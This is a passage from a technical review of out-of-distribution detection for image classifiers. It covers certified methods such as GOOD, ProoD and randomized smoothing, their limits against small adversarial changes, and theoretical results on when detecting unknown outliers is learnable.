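During training, the loss on each outlier is log(1 + u²/2), where u is the largest of these leads. Early in training u can be very large, and the logarithm keeps it from dominating the ordinary loss. A lead of 1,000 contributes 13.1, and one of 0.1 contributes 0.005. The program also starts with tiny neighbourhoods and gradually enlarges them.

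The auxiliary set contained some pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, and training for a low bound on those pictures also reduced confidence on ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the bound only to a chosen share of the outliers in each batch, those with the lowest bounds, and trained on the others without considering their neighbourhoods. The table shows the effect on the AUROC with CIFAR-100 images as test outliers.

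| Share trained with the bound | Unaltered outliers | After search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Strengthening the guarantee worsened detection of unaltered outliers. This trade-off did not appear for a classifier trained on house numbers, which are easier to tell from other pictures. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers and changes of up to 0.03, its AUROC was 99.7% on unaltered images and provably at least 98.1% in the worst case. Its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

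On CIFAR-10, the version with an 80% share was 90.1% accurate, close to the 90.7% for outlier exposure on the same kind of network. Most of the lost accuracy came from using that kind of network, because interval bounds required a fairly shallow one and standard deeper ones reach about 95%. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with OpenImages, its accuracy was 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and below 25% on CIFAR-100.

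Training a network so that its labels for ordinary pictures provably stay the same under small changes lowers accuracy even more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 71.2% for a network trained with interval bounds for that purpose. Certifying low confidence around outliers is easier because the network's output can be nearly constant there and still change quickly between the known classes.

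### ProoD: a small certified network beside a large one

Meinke and colleagues' own method, ProoD, leaves the large classifier alone and certifies only a small second network, the discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability P that an input is ordinary. If the classifier gives class k the probability q(k), the final probability is

p(k) = P q(k) + (1 − P)/K

This has the same form as the ideal output under outlier exposure. It also resembles CCU, but P comes from a trained network instead of density estimates. Adding a discriminator to an existing classifier never changes the order of the classes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

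No class probability q(k) can exceed 1, so the final confidence is at most P + (1 − P)/K. Over a whole neighbourhood this gives

highest confidence ≤ [(K − 1)/K] × (highest P) + 1/K

With ten classes and a highest P of 0.2, as in the two-unit example, the limit is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. It holds even if some image in the neighbourhood makes the large classifier 100% confident. The proof needs interval bounds only for the five-layer discriminator, so the classifier can have any design.

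Training has three stages:

1. Train the discriminator on ordinary images as they are, and on the highest P that interval bounds allow around each auxiliary outlier.
2. Add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output g, then freeze its weights.
3. Train the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to the combined probabilities.

The constant is necessary because the first stage makes the discriminator's estimates very cautious, even for ordinary images. Adding Δ = 3 multiplies the odds that an input is ordinary by exp(3), or about 20. An ordinary image with P = 0.8 then gets P = 0.99, so the classifier can be confident about it. But if P is at most 0.2 around an outlier, adding Δ raises that maximum to 0.83, and the limit on the classifier's confidence rises from 28% to 85%. Meinke and colleagues used held-out auxiliary outliers to choose the Δ that gave the best guarantee without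 worsening ordinary detection. If training could adjust Δ freely, Δ would become very large and the guarantee would disappear.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers as test outliers and changes of up to 0.01.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | After search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GOOD, 80% share | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
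| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD matches the accuracy of outlier exposure, does slightly better on unaltered house numbers and also has a proof. Its true worst-case AUROC lies between 53.3% and 54.1%, so a better search or proof technique could not change the result much. GOOD's lies between 43.4% and 76.8%, so it might be better or worse than ProoD's.

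A guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is still modest. A detector that gave every input the same score would get 50% if ties counted as half. These tests count ties as failures, so that detector would get 0% and 53.3% isn't trivial, but it is too low to rely on against deliberate changes.

The discriminator is the weak point, because its AUROC is only 72.6% even on unaltered house numbers, and its guaranteed AUROC can't be higher than that. Larger discriminators didn't help when Meinke and colleagues compared ten designs. The guarantee was much weaker for a CIFAR-100 classifier, at 19.7% on house numbers. It was stronger for a classifier of nine kinds of animal in larger ImageNet photographs, at 67.4% on aircraft and 57.5% on flowers.

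### Unsure far from the data too

ProoD also avoids the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts far from the data. It forces all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative, as in the two-unit example. The ReLU outputs that feed this layer are never negative, so each one must either stay constant or grow linearly far enough along any ray from the origin. If at least one grows, g falls without limit, P tends to zero and the final probabilities become equal.

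If we scale the picture (0.9, 0.3) by a factor α of at least 1, the example gives g = 7.6 − 12α. At α = 2, g is −16.4 and P is below one in ten million. But both units output zero everywhere along the ray through (−1, 0.5), so g stays at 2.6 and P at 93%. The theorem excludes such rays by requiring at least one ReLU output to grow.

A real discriminator has 128 units in that layer, so a ray that leaves all of them constant should be much rarer. Meinke and colleagues searched for one from 100 starting points, and P fell to zero in every direction they found. This result supports the theorem's assumption but doesn't prove that every ray meets it.

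### The limits of the guarantee

The certificate around an outlier covers only tiny changes to colour values. Brightening a picture slightly can raise many values by more than 0.01, which puts the new picture outside the neighbourhood. When Meinke and colleagues enlarged the permitted change to 8/255 (about 0.031) without retraining, the guarantee weakened only moderately. On house numbers, it fell from 53.3% to 46.9%. But even this larger neighbourhood does not contain typical shifts or rotations.

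Each certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one outlier. The guaranteed AUROC averages such bounds over a test set, so it gives no bound for an outlier outside those neighbourhoods. Interval bounds can be computed for any picture, but they may be high. If the discriminator assigns a new kind of object a 99% probability of being ordinary, the upper bound on confidence is at least 99.1%. A suitable auxiliary set is therefore as important as in plain outlier exposure.

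There is no useful bound on the number of missed outliers at a practical threshold either. When the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary images, ProoD missed 9.1% of unaltered house numbers and practically all of them after a search for alterations that raised its confidence. A tighter proof therefore could not make this bound useful. To accept 95% of ordinary images, the threshold must be low enough to include quite ambiguous ones. An altered outlier can exceed that threshold and still receive less confidence than a typical ordinary image, which is why the AUROC can be 53% even when every outlier is accepted.

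ProoD also doesn't protect ordinary images from changes that alter the labels the classifier gives them. Meinke and colleagues left this protection out because it usually lowers accuracy. They did try their discriminator with a classifier trained to withstand such changes. The combination had an AUROC of 84.5% on house numbers after a search, but a guaranteed AUROC of only 17.9% and an accuracy of 87.4%.

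### Averaging over noisy copies

Interval bounds become too loose for large networks, whereas randomized smoothing works with any network design. It adds random noise to an input many times and averages the network's outputs. The noisy copies of two similar inputs mostly fall in the same region, so their average outputs can differ only slightly. As *Position* (2025) explains, the certificate applies to this averaged classifier, not the original network, and relies on estimates from a finite number of copies.

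Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used smoothing to limit confidence around outliers. Let p be the averaged confidence at an input, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is above 1/2, the averaged confidence stays at or below

p + 0.80 × Φ⁻¹(p)

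for every change whose total length is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The total length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For p = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.253 and the limit is 80%. With σ = 0.12, as in the experiments, the change must be shorter than 0.030. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR picture, alters each value by about a seventh of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. If p is above about 0.66, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the theorem limits confidence only for inputs with an averaged confidence between 50% and about 66%.

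Outliers whose averaged confidence p is 1/2 or lower get no certificate, although the classifier handles them best. Franco and colleagues give these outliers a score of zero, so they count as successes in the guaranteed AUROC without a proved bound. The requirement that p exceed 1/2 comes from the choice of neighbourhood. Smoothing limits the slope everywhere, so a fixed radius would have given a bound for these outliers too. The published figures aren't comparable with the guarantees from interval bounds.

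The complete method, DISTRO, puts a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and here one denoising step is meant to remove small malicious changes. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over several sets of outliers, with changes of up to 0.01 to each colour value.

| Method | Unaltered | After search | Guaranteed by interval bounds |
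|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |

The denoiser improved the measured result but not the proof, which depends on the same discriminator as before. The measured gain is uncertain because, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, the denoiser's randomness makes standard searches much less effective. The gain also shrank to seven points when they retrained the methods with a common design and auxiliary set.

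In the same retrained comparison, ATOM's guaranteed AUROC is 97.6%, but its AUROC after a search is only 62.8%. These figures can't both be correct, because a search cannot find a result worse than a valid guarantee.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) use noisy copies of an input, without attempting a proof, in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. Their detector, ROSS, takes the median score of 25 copies and measures how much the scores vary. If the median is above a threshold, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the scores vary less. With a threshold of 0.8 and a median of 0.9, a typical deviation of 0.01 gives a final score of 1.4, while a deviation of 0.1 gives 0.95.

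On CIFAR-10, a search with changes of up to 8/255 lowered the AUROC of plain confidence to 3.8%. ROSS kept it at 52.7%, a large improvement but still close to chance. These searches followed the slope of the underlying score, so a search aimed at ROSS's own score might lower the AUROC further.

### Limits on how fast a score can change

A network can also have a built-in limit on how fast its output changes, known as a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 1, moving an input by 0.04 changes the score by at most 0.04. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such classifiers, points out that when the constant is known, computing a certificate requires running the network only once. The review is about keeping the labels of ordinary inputs stable, but the same reasoning applies to outliers.

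*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum AUROC directly from the scores. In the earlier example with five ordinary inputs and five outliers, 21 of the 25 pairs were in the right order. If no permitted change can move a score by more than 0.04, then in the worst case every ordinary score falls by 0.04 and every outlier's score rises by 0.04. The highest-scoring outlier rises from 0.92 to 0.96 and overtakes the two highest-scoring ordinary inputs, which fall to 0.95 and 0.91. The other pairs keep their order, so 19 are still right and the AUROC is at least 76%.

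This needs neither a search nor interval bounds, and it protects ordinary inputs as well. But the detector must first separate the two groups by a wide enough margin, which may be hard to achieve with a network whose output can change only slowly.

A certificate may also cover only false alarms. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on how often a detector that adapts while in use wrongly flags ordinary inputs. In a stress test, an attacker moved outliers towards the nearest ordinary examples in feature space. The rate of false alarms never rose, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The paper also proves that no method can avoid this kind of failure without labels.

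### Natural outliers are not worst cases

The obvious objection to all this work is that it deals with the most misleading image a malicious change to a few colour values can produce within 0.01 of a training outlier, rather than with unfamiliar objects. When a self-driving car meets its first kangaroo, the picture will almost certainly lie outside the neighbourhoods of all the training outliers, so a network could be unsure throughout those neighbourhoods and still be confident about the kangaroo.

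The CIFAR-10 experiments mostly support this objection. ACET was almost perfect around noise but did no better than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 images and images of classrooms. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the version of GOOD with the strongest guarantee had an AUROC of 70.0% on unaltered images, far below the 92.4% for outlier exposure.

In other settings, worst-case training did help with natural outliers. ACET raised the house-number classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 93.8% to 97.3%, although CEDA, which trains only on unaltered noise, had already reached 96.0%. The benefit was clearer when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with web photographs as outliers and tested them on handwritten letters. The AUROC was 92.7% for outlier exposure, 95.9% for ACET and 99.0% for GOOD. Mean confidence on the letters was 87.9%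 with outlier exposure and 27.1% with GOOD.

The neighbourhoods for digits allowed changes of up to 0.3, so training controlled the output over a much larger region than on CIFAR-10, which may explain the benefit. However, GOOD's guaranteed AUROC on the letters was only 3.3%, too low to be useful.

Chen and colleagues tested changes that can occur without an attacker. They applied 15 effects at five strengths to each outlier and counted it as missed if any of the 75 versions got past the detector. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, the share missed rose from 3.7% to 56.3%.

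This shows that a detector can fail without a carefully calculated change, but taking the worst of 75 versions exaggerates the problem. If the versions failed independently, a failure rate of 1.1% for each would produce 56.3%. The failures are probably related, so the typical rate could be higher, but the test doesn't measure how often a single blurred or foggy picture gets past the detector.

ATOM missed 25.3% in the same test, but worst-case training seems to have contributed little to this result. A version of ATOM that selected outliers the same way but trained only on unaltered ones did about as well. ACET, which also uses worst-case training, missed 66.9%, more than plain outlier exposure.

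The way a network's scores change around an input can still help detect natural outliers. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds a detector on the observation that small changes usually affect the scores of ordinary inputs less than those of outliers. Stoica and colleagues found the same effect useful on unaltered images. When they used the variation between noisy copies as well as the median score, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.8% to 45.8%.

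Certificates are most relevant when someone might deliberately disguise an outlier, for example to get a forbidden picture past a filter. They can also cover a few natural changes. If a fixed camera photographs the same foreign object twice, and sensor noise changes no colour value by more than 0.01, a bound calculated for the first picture also holds for the second. If the object has turned slightly, the bound probably does not hold.

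## Can test results or more data guarantee that unknown outliers are detected?

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold flags all of 10,000 test outliers. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − m)^10,000. This chance is about 5% when m is 0.03%, and lower when m is higher, so we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 0.03%. In general, if a detector flags all n test outliers, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n.

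The calculation requires 10,000 independent draws from the same distribution as the outliers the detector will encounter in use. Ten thousand video frames of one kangaroo provide little more information than a single draw. The test can also miss a rare kind of outlier. If electric scooters make up 0.02% of the outliers, there is a 14% chance that the test contains none, and the detector might miss every scooter it encounters later.

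*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that as the sample grows, a measured error rate approaches the true one only if the distribution stays the same. The one-input ReLU network described earlier is an example of what can go wrong when the distribution changes. With a threshold of 90%, it flags every test outlier between 6 and 10 but would miss every outlier between 80 and 90. Drawing more test outliers from the first range wouldn't reveal those misses, because the test results don't depend on where the outliers in use lie.

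This construction works against any detector that accepts some inputs outside the test set, because an out-distribution could consist entirely of such inputs. A certificate avoids the problem within one small neighbourhood because it is computed from the network's weights, not samples. A guarantee for all future outliers has to exclude some out-distributions in advance, and several groups have tried to work out which ones to exclude.

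### What counts as learning

The usual framework for such questions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Suppose a machine part is sound whenever a sensor reading is at or above some unknown value t. A program takes a set of labelled parts and uses the lowest reading of any sound part as its cut-off. It then misclassifies only sound parts with readings between t and the cut-off. Its error rate can exceed 1% only if no training part falls in the band just above t that contains 1% of all parts. With 299 training parts, the chance of that is 0.99^299, or about 5%.

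So 299 examples give an error of at most 1% ("approximately correct") with a probability of at least 95% ("probably"). The required number of examples is the same for every distribution of readings.

The program never uses the readings of the faulty parts. It doesn't need them because they are all known in advance to be lower than those of the sound parts. A detector for unknown outliers also has to learn from ordinary inputs alone, but usually nothing like this is known about the outliers.

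Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when ordinary inputs can be enough. They consider a set of pairs, each made up of an in-distribution and an out-distribution that might go with it. If α is the share of outliers among the inputs in use, the detector's error is

error = (1 − α) × (error rate on ordinary inputs) + α × (share of outliers missed)

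Detection is learnable if some algorithm comes close to the best detector that the chosen type of network can represent. With n training inputs, the algorithm's average error may exceed that detector's error by at most ε(n), which must shrink to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair in the set and, because nobody knows α during training, for every value of α.

### When ordinary inputs and outliers overlap

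Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, outliers are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and a fraction α of all inputs are outliers. A detector must either accept or reject inputs between 1 and 2, where both kinds occur. If it accepts them, it misses half the outliers and its error is α/2. If it rejects them, it flags half the ordinary inputs and its error is (1 − α)/2.

| Share of outliers, α | Error if it accepts the overlap | Error if it rejects the overlap |
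|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The right choice depends on α, and the training data contain no information about α. Adding ordinary inputs to the training data would only show more precisely where such inputs occur. Knowing the out-distribution exactly wouldn't help either.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. For a single pair of distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for every α,

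(lowest possible error) = (1 − α) × (lowest possible error on ordinary inputs) + α × (lowest possible share of outliers missed)

In the example, accepting everything gives no errors on ordinary inputs and rejecting everything misses no outliers, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is the smaller of α/2 and (1 − α)/2, so the condition fails.

The AUROC doesn't depend on α, but overlap can also make it impossible to learn a good ranking. Suppose half the ordinary inputs are at point a and half at point b. The outliers are all at a in one possible future and all at b in another. A detector that scores point a below point b has an AUROC of 75% in the first future and 25% in the second, counting ties as half. Reversing the scores swaps these results, and giving both points the same score yields 50% in both futures. The best possible AUROC is 75% in each future, but no single detector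 reaches it in both.

Fang and colleagues prove that no type of network can learn detection for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar data distributions, apart from trivial types in which every network rejects the same inputs. They add that familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap in some near-outlier tasks, and they call the feasibility of near-outlier detection an open question.

### When they don't overlap

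Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem that applies even when overlap is ruled out. It covers networks with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a type of network can sort into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for a PAC guarantee in ordinary classification, but not in outlier detection if the networks can reject any given input and at least one of them accepts infinitely many.

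For fully connected ReLU networks, they show that a large enough network can learn to detect outliers that don't overlap with ordinary inputs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but that is little help in practice because there are 256^3072 possible pictures of CIFAR size, a number with 7,399 digits. For example, a detector could accept only the exact pictures in its training set. It would never miss an outlier, but it would raise false alarms until it had seen nearly every ordinary picture.

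Two other results allow infinitely many inputs. The first assumes that the inputs are bounded and that there is a finite list of possible in-distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if each in-distribution has a "compatible" detector, one that does almost as well as possible on the ordinary inputs and on every out-distribution that might go with them. An algorithm that knew the list could identify the in-distribution and return the detector prepared for it, but a developer who doesn't know what outliers to expect has no such list.

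In the second, the outliers must not be too concentrated. Fang and colleagues fix a measure of the size of any region of inputs, and require an equal mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers to have a density between 1/b and b relative to that measure. With b = 5, a region of size 0.001 can contain at most 2 × 5 × 0.001 = 1% of the outliers. A detector that wrongly accepts only a small region can therefore miss only a small share of the outliers. The theorem also requires the total size to be finite, and the type of network to be limited in complexity and include a perfect detector for every pair.

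### A gap too narrow to notice

These definitions require one error limit ε(n) to hold for all the pairs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) asked whether detection becomes possible if the amount of data needed can depend on the in-distribution. Under this condition, which they call non-uniform learnability, the algorithm can collect as many ordinary inputs as it needs, but it must eventually stop and return a detector that is probably approximately correct.

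A lack of overlap between ordinary inputs and outliers turns several negative results into positive ones, but it is still not enough to guarantee detection. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Ordinary inputs are spread evenly, except for a gap one millionth wide at an unknown position, and all the outliers lie in the middle of the gap.

A thousand training inputs won't reveal the gap, because even if there were no gap, the chance that any of them would fall in that stretch is only 0.1%. The detector therefore can't depend on where the gap is, so if it accepts 95% of the line, it misses every outlier for 95% of the gap's possible positions. A hundred million inputs would reveal this gap, but not one a million times narrower. The algorithm has to stop at some point, and a narrower gap could still remain undetected.

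Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of inlier and outlier distributions that don't overlap, where α is the fraction of inputs that are outliers. If 10% of inputs are outliers, this limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts every input.

Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang's group that a perfect detector can be learned if it belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary classification. The class in the counterexample has a VC dimension of only 1. Its simplicity doesn't help because the training data still don't show where the outliers are.

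### A known minimum distance

But a detector can guarantee that it catches every outlier if we know that every outlier is more than some distance τ from every ordinary input. It accepts every input within τ of a training input and rejects all others. This works however small the training set is, and extra data only reduce false alarms.

Suppose ordinary inputs lie between 0 and 10 and τ is 1. The detector divides this range into ten cells of length 1 and accepts everything in a cell once it contains a training input. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly, the chance that a particular cell is still empty after 60 training inputs is 0.9^60, or 0.18%. The chance that any of the ten is empty is at most ten times that, or 1.8%. So after 60 training inputs, the detector has no misses and at least a 98% chance of having no false alarms.

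If the ordinary inputs have some other distribution, a cell that they rarely fall into may stay empty for a long time, but it causes few false alarms for the same reason. For any distribution, the expected false alarm rate after n training inputs is at most 10/(2.718 × n). With 368 inputs, it is at most 1%.

This bound depends on the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-sized picture has 3,072 colour values. If each ranges from 0 to 1, and the distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any colour value, the same argument needs 2^3072 cells, or about 10^925, even if outliers are always more than 0.5 away. Real photographs probably occupy very few of these cells, so many fewer training pictures might be enough, but the proof can't use that without a further assumption. It is also doubtful that pictures of unfamiliar objects are always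 this far away in pixel values. They might be in a network's features, but only if the network has learned features that distinguish them.

If we don't know how widely the ordinary inputs are spread, no fixed amount of data is enough. Suppose the inputs form a million small islands, all more than τ apart, and half the islands contain ordinary inputs while the other half contain outliers, arranged arbitrarily. From a thousand training inputs, a detector can learn which kind of input is on at most a thousand islands. It can only guess about the remaining islands, of which there are at least 999,000. If it accepts a fifth of those at random, it misses about a fifth of their outliers and flags about four fifths of their ordinary inputs.

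Garov and Chaudhuri's "no free lunch" theorem generalises this example. It assumes that there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that could be divided between ordinary inputs and outliers in every possible way, and that the probabilities within each group can vary freely. No fixed sample size is then enough for every pair of ordinary and outlier distributions.

A smooth outlier density can replace the assumption of a minimum distance between outliers and ordinary inputs. Suppose the density changes by at most C × r over a distance r. If the two groups don't overlap, it is zero at every ordinary input, so it is at most C × r at a distance r from one. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, C = 1, and a detector accepts everything within 0.001 of a training input. The outliers' density is at most 0.001 there, so if the accepted stretches have a total length of 10, they contain at most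 10 × 0.001 = 1% of the outliers. A similar argument works if the density of ordinary inputs is smooth. The detector then estimates that density and accepts only inputs where it is high enough.

Smoothness rules out the narrow gap from the earlier example, because an out-distribution concentrated at one point has no smooth density, and the density of the ordinary inputs drops abruptly at the edges of the gap. But the developer has to know C beforehand, and can't learn from ordinary inputs how smooth the density of unseen outliers is.

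The table summarises these results. The last two rows cover the case where inputs have at least two dimensions and ordinary inputs fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

| What the developer knows | Learnable if the amount of data may vary? | Learnable with a fixed amount of data? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Minimum distance τ | Yes | If ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
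| No overlap, one density smooth with known constants | Yes | If ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, convex region | No | No |
| No overlap, convex region, in-distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Stronger assumptions allow more specific results. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that the classes and the outliers have Gaussian distributions with the same shape but different centres. Their detector gives each input a score for every class, which is lower the farther the input is from the class's centre in Mahalanobis distance, and adds up these scores. They prove limits on the difference between the average total scores of ordinary inputs and outliers. Detection improves as the outliers' centre moves away from the classes and gets worse as the number of dimensions rises.

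With one class and outliers centred at a distance of 4 from its centre, the outliers become harder to detect as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, the average squared distance from the class centre is 2 for ordinary inputs and 18 for outliers. In 3,072 dimensions, the averages are 3,072 and 3,088, and individual inputs typically differ from their group's average by about 78, so the two groups are almost indistinguishable by this measure. Even in low dimensions, the result covers only outliers with the assumed shape.

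### What auxiliary outliers change

Fang and colleagues, like Garov and Chaudhuri, assume that training uses no outliers, and they explicitly leave outlier exposure aside. Auxiliary outliers remove the difficulty if the outliers the classifier meets in use come from the same distribution. The task is then to distinguish two groups given examples of both, so the usual PAC guarantees for classification apply.

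Training on auxiliary outliers doesn't remove the difficulty of detecting other outliers. The impossibility theorems cover every algorithm that builds a detector from ordinary inputs. If a developer always uses the same auxiliary collection, we can treat that collection as part of the algorithm, like the choice of network. The theorems then apply to outlier exposure too, as long as the possible out-distributions remain as varied as before. In the example with the narrow gap, auxiliary outliers between 2 and 3 would teach the detector to reject that range, but wouldn't help it find the gap that lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

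An auxiliary set supports a guarantee only under an assumption that connects it to the real outliers, such as that the distance between the two distributions is limited or that the developer can list the sources of future outliers.

Sekeh and Wisell (2026) make an assumption of this second kind in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*. They study models like CLIP that learn a series of image collections, or "environments". The outliers for one environment are images from the others. The detector compares an image with the names of the current classes and uses the highest similarity as its score.

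Their guarantees depend on the gap between the average scores of ordinary pictures and outliers. They use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the share of scores that can lie at least t below their average to

s²/(s² + t²)

where s is the standard deviation. The same limit holds for scores at least t above the average. Suppose that ordinary pictures average 0.30 and outliers 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for both. A threshold of 0.25 is 0.05 from each average, so the detector misclassifies at most 14% of either group. If the outliers average 0.29 and the threshold is 0.295, the limit is 94%, which is almost useless.

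Sekeh and Wisell call outliers with a large gap "soft" and those with a small gap "hard". For hard outliers, any threshold that keeps the ordinary pictures also accepts these outliers at nearly the same guaranteed rate. They also show that pooling the class names from all environments can only increase the number of outliers accepted at a given threshold, because an additional name can raise a picture's highest similarity but never lower it. Someone with pictures from every environment can calculate the gaps in advance, but the result doesn't cover pictures from an environment that wasn't included.

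### Bounds on false alarms

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new input with a held-out calibration set, can guarantee a limit on false alarms without any assumption about outliers, but it doesn't limit how many outliers are missed. Suppose we have the confidences of 999 ordinary inputs that we didn't use for training, and we flag a new input if its confidence is below the 50th lowest of these. If the new input is also ordinary and comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50 and getting flagged.

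This holds for any classifier, however bad. A detector that gave each input a random score would also have 5% false alarms, but it would miss 95% of outliers. The false alarm rate depends only on the scores of ordinary inputs, whereas the miss rate depends on the scores of outliers, which the calibration set doesn't contain.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) write in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* that, for this reason, most earlier work controlled only false alarms. They argue that misses matter more when safety is at stake. To limit misses, a developer needs some information about the outliers that actually occur.

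### Learning from unlabelled inputs in use

A system in use collects such information automatically, because its inputs are a mixture of ordinary inputs and real outliers. Nobody has labelled these inputs, but Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed that labels aren't always necessary. In one of their examples, a survey of freshwater insects, the training set contains known species, new samples also include unknown ones, and biologists may have a good idea of how common those are.

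Take any score that tends to be higher for outliers. Let F_ord, F_out and F_mix be the shares of ordinary inputs, outliers and mixed inputs that score at or below a threshold. If a share α of the mixture consists of outliers, then

F_mix = (1 − α) F_ord + α F_out

and therefore

F_out = [F_mix − (1 − α) F_ord]/α

Suppose 10% of the insects in new samples belong to unknown species. At some threshold, 90% of the known insects and 81.5% of all insects in the new samples score too low to be flagged. The share of unknown insects missed is then (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1, or 5%. The biologists can measure this miss rate without identifying any unknown insects, and then choose the highest threshold that keeps it low enough.

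Random variation in the samples adds an error. To keep it below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have n ordinary and n mixed inputs, where

n > (1/2) × log[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

To guarantee with 95% certainty that at most 10% of outliers get through, we could aim for an estimated miss rate of 5% and allow an error of ε = 5%. This takes about 315,000 inputs of each kind if 10% of inputs are outliers (α = 10%), and about 35 million if only 1% are.

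These numbers are conservative, but small samples did miss the target in simulations. When the target was 98% detection and outliers made up 1% of the mixture, the method detected an average of 71% of outliers with 100 inputs of each kind and 93% with 10,000.

The guarantee holds however good or bad the score is. A poor score only causes more false alarms, because the threshold has to be very low to catch enough outliers. On six standard datasets, between 4% and 27% of ordinary inputs were flagged as outliers.

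The method requires α or an upper limit on it. If it uses an upper limit, the score must also tend to be higher for outliers than for ordinary inputs. Overestimating α is safe but can cause many more false alarms. In one set of tests, overestimates of up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by one to five points and the false alarm rate by one to 34 points. The 2022 paper compares several ways of estimating α from the data. Some worked reasonably well in tests, but the original guarantee doesn't apply if the estimate might be too low.

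The guarantee also requires future outliers to come from the same distribution as those already in the mixture, although their share may change. It doesn't cover a new species that arrives next year. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues add that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose outliers unlike any in the sample.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use the mixture to train a new detector. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), has four steps:

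1. Train a classifier on labelled ordinary inputs.
2. For each unlabelled input, treat the classifier's prediction as the correct label and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Subtract the average gradient of the training inputs.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each input by the square of its gradient's length in that direction.
4. Treat inputs with high scores as probable outliers, and train a yes-or-no detector to separate them from the labelled inputs.

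For example, suppose three unlabelled inputs have the gradients (3, 1), (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.1) after the subtraction. The gradients vary most along the direction (3, 1). The scores are 10, 0.025 and 0.025, so only the first input counts as a probable outlier.

Du and colleagues prove that, with at least 89% probability, the detector's error exceeds the lowest possible error for a detector of its type by only a limited amount. This amount is small if there is enough data, a classifier can achieve a low loss on ordinary inputs, and the mixture's gradients differ enough from those of ordinary inputs. The loss must also change smoothly with the weights, and a model with more weights needs more data. As in the insect example, the guarantee covers only the out-distribution already in the mixture.

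Their main experiments meet this last condition by design. For each test, they mixed ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures with outliers from one dataset, which made up 10% of the mixture, and then tested the detector on outliers from the same dataset. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures, SAL missed 1.9% of outliers on average, while plain confidence missed 79.9%. Outlier exposure missed 18.9%, but it was at a disadvantage because it used the whole mixture as its auxiliary set, so 90% of its "outliers" were ordinary pictures.

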